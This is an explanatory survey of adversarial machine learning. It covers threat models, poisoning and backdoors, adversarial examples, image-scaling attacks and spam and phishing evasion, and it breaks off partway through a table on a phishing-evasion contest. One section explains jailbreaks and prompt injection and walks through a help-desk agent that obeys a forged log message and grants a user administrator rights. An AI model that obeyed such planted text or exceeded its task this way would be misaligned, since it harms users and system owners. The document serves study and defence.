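# Threat models and attack-defence cycles in the security of machine learning systems

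## What is a threat model, and what can be attacked in a machine learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition, the vision software of self-driving cars and, more recently, chatbots and other programs built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more text. An attacker may want such a system to make a particular mistake, stop working, reveal private data, or help with something its developer forbids. The field dates from about 2004. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers since 2021.

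In security engineering, a threat model is a written statement of what an author assumes about the attacker. Researchers disagree about whether to study weaknesses of the learning algorithm or of the whole system around it, and about how much anyone gains when one paper proposes a defence, the next breaks it and a third repairs it. Both arguments depend heavily on these assumptions.

### From training data to action

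A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference between the model's outputs and the correct answers in a large set of examples. The developer then measures accuracy on examples held back from training, freezes the parameters, and uses the model on new inputs.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested mail filters that are simple enough to follow by hand. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. In the popular naive Bayes filter, the weight is the logarithm of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate). The filter adds up the weights of a message's words, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total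 passes a threshold. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, which gave them just under 290,000 weighted features.

High accuracy on held-back examples is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that the statistical theory behind such tests concerns average error on data from the same source as the training data. A model can score very well and still be wrong across regions where ordinary inputs seldom fall. A spammer will deliberately search for messages in those regions.

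A deployed model is part of a larger system. Papernot and colleagues describe a pipeline in which sensors or databases capture an input, software converts it into features, the model produces an output, and another system or a person acts on it. In a self-driving car, the camera image becomes pixels, the model's output means "stop sign", and the car brakes. At a mail provider, a server receives the message, software splits it into words, the model totals the weights, the threshold turns the total into a decision, and the message goes to the inbox or the junk folder. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that network intrusion detectors may send traffic that matches a known signature down a separate route with no machine learning in it. The *model* is the trained component, and the *system*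 is the model plus everything that feeds it, checks it and acts on its output. An attacker can tamper with something at each stage, and also with the earlier collection and labelling of the training data.

### The four elements of a threat model

A threat model for machine learning states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) define each element precisely.

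The attacker's goal specifies the kind of harm, whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or any input, and whether the attack needs a specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. A spammer, for example, needs the filter to label the spammer's own messages "legitimate". Knowledge covers what the attacker has of the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Capability covers which data the attacker can change, whether at training time or only in use, and what limits apply to the changes. For example, a malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage.

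The attacker's strategy follows from their goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses x′ from Φ(x) to maximise A(x′, θ). Here x is the original input, Φ(x) is the set of altered versions within the attacker's capability, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and A measures how well a version serves the goal. For an image classifier, Φ(x) is usually the set of images within some fixed distance of the original. If the attacker wants any wrong answer, A can be the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is positive when the image is misclassified.

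Defences are hard to test because a claim of security covers every x′ in Φ(x), but an experiment tries only those that the experimenter's search finds. A defence can therefore look strong because a weak search missed the inputs that defeat it.

### Attacks by stage and aim

Security engineers have long sorted attacks by whether they damage integrity (the system gives wrong results that suit the attacker), availability (legitimate users can no longer rely on the system) or confidentiality (secrets get out). Vassilev and colleagues keep these categories but call confidentiality "privacy", because researchers already use that word for both theft of the model and exposure of the people in its training data. For generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker wants the system to perform well on a task that its owner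 has tried to prevent.

| Aim | Attacks during training | Attacks on a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Poisoning that changes the answer on chosen inputs; backdoors | Adversarial examples; prompt injection |
| Availability | Poisoning that degrades the model across the board | Inputs that consume excessive computation; prompt injection that disables a function |
| Confidentiality ("privacy" in NIST's terms) | Backdoors that cause a generative model to leak data | Extraction of training data or of the model; tests of whether a person's record was in the training data; prompt injection that sends out a user's data |
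| Misuse (generative AI) | Backdoors that switch off restrictions; further training that removes refusals | Jailbreaks |

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case in which an attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail, which makes a filter useless. A backdoor is a narrower kind of poisoning. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker must present the trigger to the trained model, whereas most other poisoning attacks require no further action after training.

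An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model handles it wrongly, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign. The attacker does not need access to the model's training to make one.

Language models brought two further attacks that people often confuse. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a language model to produce what its developer forbids. In *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads, so that it acts against its user's intent, and the user is usually the victim. For example, a web page that someone asks an assistant to summarise may contain a hidden command. NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. It traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions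 and data through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, able to act through tools such as files, email or a browser.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows all of a model's internals, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Such an attacker can gather similar pictures, train a substitute model, use full knowledge of the substitute to design an attack, and try that attack on the real target. Attacks often transfer in this way, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection.

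Authors use these labels loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues found that Shan and colleagues call an attacker without the training data "white-box", while Hui and colleagues call a nearly identical attacker "grey-box". It is often unclear whether the "box" is the model or the whole system. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preprocessing before it has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the box labels and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

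Defenders must decide how much to assume the attacker knows, a question cryptographers have settled for their own field. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. Designs leak through captured equipment or former staff, and an army can change a key far more easily than a design. Machine learning models leak too. Papernot and colleagues mention models that companies compress and ship on smartphones, where a determined person can recover the internals. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender of a machine learning system should assume that the attacker knows which defence is in place and how it works. The analogy is imperfect because most machine learning defences have no equivalent of a key, and a full white-box test also gives the attacker the trained parameters. Apruzzese and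 colleagues also defend research on less informed attackers, arguing that such attackers are a likely threat in practice.

An *adaptive attack* is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Biggio and Roli illustrate its importance with a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov built and attacked themselves in 2013. Against a non-linear classifier, the most aggressive evasion they could conceive succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation and guessed that the classifier's non-linearity protected it, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then wrote a successful attack for non-linear classifiers that followed the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest). Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that non-linear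 PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, so the low success rate had been specific to their first attack.

### Two threat models for one mail filter

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) calls a clear threat model crucial to any meaningful discussion of security, and *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) takes the same view. Any system is secure against an attacker who can do nothing and insecure against one who can do anything, so calling a system "secure" is meaningful only once an author specifies the attacker.

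Two threat models can be illustrated with Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes spam filter. They scaled its weights so that the median blocked spam message scores exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, the feature that most strongly indicates legitimate mail has a weight of −0.1329.

| | Bounded threat model | Open threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Turn a blocked message into a delivered one | Put a sales pitch in front of readers |
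| Knowledge | Everything, including every weight | Whatever a spammer can find out, including by sending test messages to an account of their own |
| Capability | Add up to seven words to the text | Make any change that leaves the pitch readable; use mail accounts as any customer can |
| Strategy | Add the seven words with the most negative weights | Whatever is cheapest |

Under the bounded threat model, the attacker's seven words can lower a score by at most 7 × 0.1329 = 0.93. This is less than 1, so at least half of the spam that the filter now blocks stays blocked whatever words the attacker picks. This guarantee is a small certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. It holds even though the attacker knows every weight, so it also respects Kerckhoffs's principle. Lowd and Meek's other filter, a maximum entropy model, let through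 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But its most negative weight is −0.6346, so the same arithmetic protects the median message against only one added word.

A spammer can easily defeat the naive Bayes filter under the open threat model, which does not limit them to seven words. Lowd and Meek chose words that are frequent in Reuters news stories and rare in public archives of spam, and estimated that adding 112 of them would get the median message past this filter without any access to it. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Spammers can also put the pitch in an image, as many did from 2005, so that the filter has no incriminating words to score. If the provider retrains the filter on customers' labels, a spammer with enough accounts can shift its weights by mislabelling mail.

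The proof remains true, but it covers only additions of seven words. Anyone who cites it as evidence that the filter stops spam is assuming a different attacker from the one in the proof. It can also be a mistake to conclude that spam will get through because the text classifier is easy to fool, since a provider that limits how much mail a new sender may send could still hold off most spammers. The dispute over framing is about whether research should start from the classifier or from the provider's whole operation.

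A threat model can also give the attacker too much power. Mohaisen and Chen criticise attacks on malware detectors that alter the numerical features midway through the pipeline. A real attacker submits a file, and there may be no working file that produces those features. Serban and colleagues warn more generally that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real one.

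### From spam filters to deep networks

The field began with spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains. Their spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivered message is worth. Their filter accounts for those changes in advance, and in experiments it greatly outperformed an ordinary one. The analysis assumed that each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn just by querying a filter. They showed that an attacker could efficiently learn enough to attack linear classifiers.

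In 2006 Barreno and colleagues drew up a taxonomy that separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model. Later schemes, including Biggio and Roli's, build on it. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues presented a gradient attack on non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that deep networks for object recognition misclassify images after changes too small for a person to see. They were trying to understand what the networks had learned, not to study security, and had expected that only visible changes to an image would change its label.

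The result of Szegedy and colleagues drew in thousands of researchers, who also adopted their way of posing the problem. They had searched for the *smallest* change that alters the label, which is a sensible way to measure how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli object that an attacker has no reason to keep the change small, and will use the full range of permitted changes to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy against steadily stronger attacks, because the classifier that is more accurate without an attacker may be the first to collapse under attack. Serban and colleagues complain that much of the work on deep networks overlooked the older literature and, with it, the importance of threat modelling.

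### Reactive and proactive arms races

In an attack-defence cycle, attackers find a way past a defence, defenders respond, and attackers adapt again. Biggio and Roli distinguish two forms. In a *reactive* arms race, the attacker studies the deployed system and attacks it, then the designer analyses the attack and builds a countermeasure. This happened with image spam. When spammers moved their text into pictures, filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep spam programs out. Filter makers responded by training classifiers on the visual features of the images. Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other methods.

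In a *proactive* arms race, the designer anticipates attacks before releasing the system. The designer writes down a threat model, simulates the attacks it allows, adds countermeasures where the damage would justify them, and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli favour this approach because a purely reactive defender can never stop a previously unseen attack. However, the simulations cover only the attackers the designer thought to include, and these simulated attackers may be weaker than real ones.

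Most of the published attack-defence cycle is proactive in Biggio and Roli's sense, because researchers simulate the attacks, often on models that no one has deployed. But the papers still follow a reactive order, with each defence designed to counter the last attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of defences that their designers tested against relatively weak attackers and that others then broke with stronger ones.

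## Should security be framed around the learning algorithm or the whole system?

Most papers in the published attack-defence cycle study a model by itself. A researcher takes a trained image classifier, lets a simulated attacker alter its inputs within some limit, and counts the mistakes. Critics, many of them from systems security, object that nobody deploys a classifier by itself, and that an attacker will target whichever part of the system is easiest to break. The two camps agree on most of the facts but disagree about which attackers deserve study and how much a product's owner can learn from a result on an isolated model.

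### The case for studying the algorithm

Researchers can measure progress on the standard problem, a special case of the optimisation that Biggio and Roli describe. The attacker adds to an image a change δ whose size is at most ε. Size usually means the largest change to any one pixel, or the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The attacker usually tries to maximise the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the strongest such change anyone has found. Two laboratories can run this test on the same images with the same ε and compare results, which they could not do with a bank's whole operation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that the researchers who popularised the standard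 problem meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

A flaw in a learning method also turns up in many products at once. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), who are critics of this research, note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most computer vision systems start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. An attacker can therefore guess a good deal about a system without seeing inside it. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer's paper, adds in a dissenting passage that the number of errors a model makes matters little for security. He thinks it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. In most undefended networks, a single step along the sign of the gradient finds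 an error with very high probability. A better training method would help everyone who uses such networks, whereas a mail provider's limit on new senders protects only that provider.

Robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to larger ones. A change that nobody can see leaves the content of an image intact, so a model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand the invisible ones.

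The last argument extends the case for proactive defence. Training on samples of known attacks helps little once attackers adapt to the new model, whereas a result that holds for every δ within the limit also covers attackers who have not yet appeared. Ordinary testing cannot replace such a result, since Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

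In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, a Google researcher known for breaking defences, urges the field to attack and defend real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Carlini argues that these systems expose limits in current tools that laboratory models do not.

### Which changes an attacker can make

Gilmer and colleagues accept that small changes to inputs are scientifically interesting, but they object when papers justify this research by its value for security. They sort attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, and look for a plausible example of each kind.

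| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered visibly as long as the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
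| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam; malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Well over fifty defence papers assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. The closest realistic setting is one where the attacker's changes must be unnoticeable, and it is the only setting for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video visibly because viewers will put up with it, and a spammer can write the message from scratch. The usual measures of how much an input has changed are also poor guides to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by these measures.

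Many of the motivating stories describe attacks that would be easier without involving machine learning. Instead of putting stickers on a stop sign, an attacker could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars must plan for missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate. Someone who has to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the software.

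Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes protects a model against other kinds of change. They used the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had survived many attacks within its stated limit, a change of at most 0.3 to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, people could still recognise the digits, but the model's accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew randomly angled lines across the image, needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake. Resistance to small changes may be necessary, but on MNIST it was far from sufficient.

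An attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs and so make the model more vulnerable to this attack.

### Failures outside the model

Gilmer and colleagues argued from scenarios, whereas *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed machine learning software with millions of users. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, found that the weaknesses often lay in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one case, a model failed to stop an invalid input, so the models after it processed a kind of data they had not been trained to handle. An attacker who designed such an input could compromise the whole system, and making each model more accurate would not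 have fixed the logic between them.

Even with complete knowledge of the software and the models, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several bad inputs. They want designers to think in terms of *work factor*, the effort an attack requires, and to accept that perfect security is usually out of reach. They neither name the product nor count the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the evidence is.

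Evtimov and colleagues also found that the usual systems security remedies work poorly for machine learning. Programmers normally reject invalid inputs, and a car should likewise ignore a picture of a stop sign that someone projects onto the road. But the standard image collections label printed and projected objects just like real ones, so training on them does not teach a model to tell them apart. A second model trained to do so would probably have adversarial examples of its own. Updates are also slow, because programs that rely on a model's stored outputs may need the old version to keep running beside the new one. The researchers had more success when they left the main model unchanged and added separate defences around it that engineers could replace quickly.

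The image-scaling attack fools a system even though its model classifies the input it receives correctly. Most networks accept images of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks each picture first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture that looks like a sheep to a person but becomes a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's commercial image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94, which was correct for the picture that reached the model.

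*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to the way scaling software samples an image. The software computes each new pixel from a small window of old ones, then moves the window along by the ratio of the old size to the new. If the step is wider than the window, the software skips the pixels in between. When a picture shrinks from 2,240 pixels square to 224, for example, the simplest method copies one pixel from each block of 100 and ignores the other 99. An attacker who changes the copied pixel in each block controls everything the model receives, while a person looking at the full picture sees mostly unchanged pixels.

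The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model. Common software offers few options, and Xiao and colleagues worked out enough by trial to fool services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Even a perfectly robust network would not stop the attack, since the shrunken image can be a flawless picture of a wolf. The fix belongs in the scaling step, where it can be unusually thorough because scaling software follows a short, well-defined procedure. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring and colleagues identified exactly which pixels the software reads and cleaned those before it runs. Their defence blocks every variant of the attack, and it held up against attackers who knew about it. Deep networks are too complex for anyone to analyse this completely. Yet the paper did not greatly shift attention to preprocessing, which *On the Detection of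 Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) still described as a neglected attack surface.

### What an attack presupposes and what robustness costs

Some published attacks start from a position that few attackers could reach. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes three questions for judging whether an attack is plausible. What must the attacker already have? Would a successful attack point to a larger security problem unrelated to machine learning, such as weak passwords or a lack of monitoring? Do solutions to that problem already exist?

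Eykholt and colleagues try the questions on a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse looks at a patient's records without good reason and makes other requests to hide this from the hospital's anomaly detector. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector, which a hospital's IT department would normally control, and must also know who else has been opening records. With a full week's log, about 82,500 entries, the illicit request succeeded 77% of the time and the covering requests 100%. With 30% of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% is some 24,700 entries, and they estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 in a week. That comparison is rough, because one patient can generate several entries, but the gap is very wide. Someone in IT could get both the log and the detector, but could also simply bypass the detector.

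Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the model unchanged. An attacker without the model's parameters usually has to send it many nearly identical images to find one that works. Against an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on attacks generated against it, such an attack succeeded in all 100 trials and took about 72 queries on average. When they added a detector that raises an alarm if a query closely resembles one of the last 50, the attack succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials. The detector raised no false alarms on more than 117,000 photographs of landmarks, many of them presumably similar.

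An attacker can avoid detection by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. With more than 35 rounds of padding, the attack succeeded almost every time. Padding takes time and sometimes costs money, and an attacker who uses too little triggers the alarm. But an attacker could also use innocent-looking queries to train a substitute model, then attack the substitute without being monitored.

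Supporters of strict testing reply that a defence must work against every permitted attack, while an attacker needs only one that succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues answer that this is very hard to prove, especially without a realistic threat model, and that reviewers reject useful defences as a result. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. This fits their explanation, but the count would look the same if most proposed defences did not work.

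Raff and colleagues distinguish security from robustness, which people often conflate. Security covers the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying a model, while robustness covers only the mechanisms that counter adversarial machine learning. They ask whether a robust model is worth using, since robust models take far more computation to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

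Their cost model weighs these mistakes against the attacks prevented. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, the robust model has accuracy A − z, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Attacks always fool the ordinary model, but they fool the robust model only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. If every mistake costs the same and training is free, the two models break even when z = Ap. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

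Real robust models do not come close to that assumption. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the ordinary classifier of Eykholt and colleagues labelled 93.07% of unaltered images and 2.25% of attacked ones correctly. Their adversarially trained classifier scored 82.60% and 51.59%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about 17.5% of inputs before the robust model did less harm overall. If a successful attack does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 1%. Whether to use the robust model therefore depends heavily on the business. A photo-sorting app has little reason to accept lower accuracy on unaltered images, though a bank may have good reason to.

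The calculation wrongly treats p as fixed. Attackers respond to incentives, and an easily fooled model that protects money will attract more of them. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other firms build on.

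### When the right answer depends on who asked

Unlike a picture of a stop sign, which has one correct label, a command to delete a file may be a routine request from the file's owner or an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a document. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that the security of agents depends on whether an action is authorised in its context. One of them thought of an ordinary reason why a user might want each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for prompt injection. For example, an agent that emails someone's passport and bank details to an outsider may be leaking them to a thief or sending them to an agency that the user hired to arrange a visa.

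They propose checking four properties at every step, and illustrate them with a help-desk agent investigating why a user called Bob cannot log in. The agent reads a forged message in the support logs claiming that Bob is an administrator and should have extra privileges for testing. It accepts the message, although the sender has no authority to give it orders (a failure of *source authorisation*). It then replaces the investigation with a new goal (a failure of *task alignment*) and gives Bob administrator rights, which the investigation did not call for (a failure of *action alignment*). Finally, it stores the false claim that Bob is an administrator, and a later session relies on it (a failure of *data isolation*). Blocking any of these steps would have interrupted the attack.

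Siu and colleagues argue that making the model more robust is not enough. Training can teach a model to refuse recognisably harmful requests, but granting administrator rights is a normal help-desk task. Ordinary permissions are not enough either, because they establish only that the agent may change accounts, not whose instruction it is following or whether a particular change serves the current task.

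The argument is strongest against filters that look only at the wording of an instruction, since the same words can come from a user or an attacker. It is weaker against the test suites, because an agent that carries out an injected task has obeyed someone with no authority over it. That is a violation by Siu and colleagues' own definition, even if the action would be harmless in another context. They also have not built a system that makes all four checks. To judge whether an action fits the task, they suggest existing tools that include another language model, which an attacker could also try to fool. Some designers prefer to treat the model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it.

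Jailbreaks fit the scheme differently because the person making the request is a legitimate user, so checking the source does not help. The system has to detect that the request itself is forbidden, and chatbots rely largely on a trained model to do this.

### Both framings in one law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty applies to the system, which must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. As part of that duty, providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against weaknesses specific to AI: poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

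The EU AI Act does not divide robustness from security as Raff and colleagues do. Article 15 treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A provider whose system faces a real risk from adversarial examples needs more than a firewall, and high robust accuracy does not exempt it from securing the rest of the system. The article sets no minimum score for robustness or cybersecurity. Its reference to unauthorised third parties fits prompt injection by an outsider better than a jailbreak by a paying customer.

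### One identity check under each framing

Both Eykholt and colleagues and Raff and colleagues discuss a fraud against the Chinese tax authorities, who used face recognition to confirm people's identities. The fraudsters obtained high-definition photographs of other people, animated them with a deepfake app, and fed the videos to the recognition software through a modified phone that bypassed its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices, and Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million.

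A researcher who framed the problem around the algorithm would have made small changes to photographs of faces and measured how often the recogniser matched them to the wrong person. Even a perfect score on this test would not have prevented the fraud, because the videos showed the people whose identities the fraudsters were stealing. A second model, which checks that the face belongs to a live person, did make a mistake. A test using small changes to genuine footage would probably have missed that weakness too, because the fraudsters had generated a whole video.

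A systems engineer would have asked how the video reached the software, and might have noticed that the software accepted whatever the phone sent. The app also seems to have allowed unlimited attempts. Raff and colleagues suggest that the authorities could have required people to register in person and then sign their invoices with a cryptographic key, which would have made a stolen face far less useful.

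The systems approach can also miss attacks on the model itself. If the authorities had kept face recognition and secured the path from the camera, a fraudster could still have stood in front of a genuine camera wearing a mask, or the kind of patterned glasses that researchers have used to fool face recognition. Whether this works depends on what the models have learned, which nobody can determine from a diagram of the system. Someone has to attack the models and measure the results, which would also matter to every other organisation that uses the same software. The cryptographic key avoids the question by making the face less important, but it would not help a stadium whose cameras look for banned visitors, because those visitors would not register for a key.

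## What do attackers of deployed systems do?

The fraudsters who deceived the Chinese tax authorities did so without needing to compute tiny changes to an image. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include engineers from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, argue that this is typical. They say attackers of machine learning systems mostly rely on guesswork and familiar tricks, while researchers concentrate on attacks that hardly anyone carries out.

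### Facebook's spam defence

At Facebook, a classifier that reads the content is only the last of four layers of defence against spam. Papers on evading spam detectors usually assume that a single classifier reads each message and allows or blocks it, and that the sender can see the decision. Under that assumption, a spammer could submit variations of a message until one got through.

| Layer | What it checks | What it catches |
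|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether software is performing the action | Bots and scripts, including rapid repeated queries |
| Access | Whether the sender obtained the right to post legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | How fast the account acts, what it does and whom it contacts | Spamming, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
| Application | The content itself | Nudity, hate speech, gun sales |

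The first layer stops the usual black-box attack, which needs many queries in a short time. The third layer works because each spam post earns little. Few people who see an advertisement for counterfeit sunglasses buy a pair, so a spammer has to post far more than an ordinary user would. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal account would be harder to catch but would earn very little, and Facebook can tolerate missing a few of them.

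A blocked spammer does not learn which layer blocked them. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit instead of a ban. Another component chooses the response, and the same post may disappear one time and trigger a CAPTCHA another. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system *invisible* when the people subject to it cannot tell whether, when or why it acted. Most published attacks depend on feedback that such a system does not give.

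This account comes from inside the company. It describes what a spammer has to get past, but gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops or how many spammers succeed.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to collect passwords or payment details. Apruzzese and colleagues studied how real phishers evade machine learning by examining the logs of a commercial phishing detector. It uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare a page's appearance with the genuine site's and find login forms. Pages that it cannot classify with confidence go to a human analyst.

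In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered only the 40 sites that phishers imitated most, which left 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 pages that might be adversarial examples. The detector had marked most of the others as uncertain only because they differed from its training data, for example by showing a company's new logo. The researchers then worked out what the creator of each of the 100 pages had done.

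| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeating forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a pattern to the background | 8 |
| Disguising the words around the login form | 6 |
| Masking part of the image | 3 |

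The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. None of the tactics requires computing a gradient. Blurring, cropping and stretching interfere with the software that reads text in images, and phishers have used them for decades. Some pages misspelled a word such as "password", and six had neither a logo nor a company name.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure how the phishers arrived at these designs, and that only the attacker could settle the question. An optimisation program that was allowed to blur and crop images might well produce similar designs, and nobody can reliably tell its output from a guess that happened to work. Their conclusion therefore rests partly on the argument that a phisher who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to do anything harder.

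The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because a phishing page that the detector classified as harmless would not have gone to an analyst. If optimised pages work better than crude ones, they are the pages most likely to be missing. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these cause a commercial detector real trouble, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced.

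### Queries and effort in two contests

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure against the records of a 2021 contest. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had made.

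| Place | Queries | Record of the team's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people; first submission on day 31, last on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; first submission on day 5, last on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated; submissions from day 17 to day 42 |

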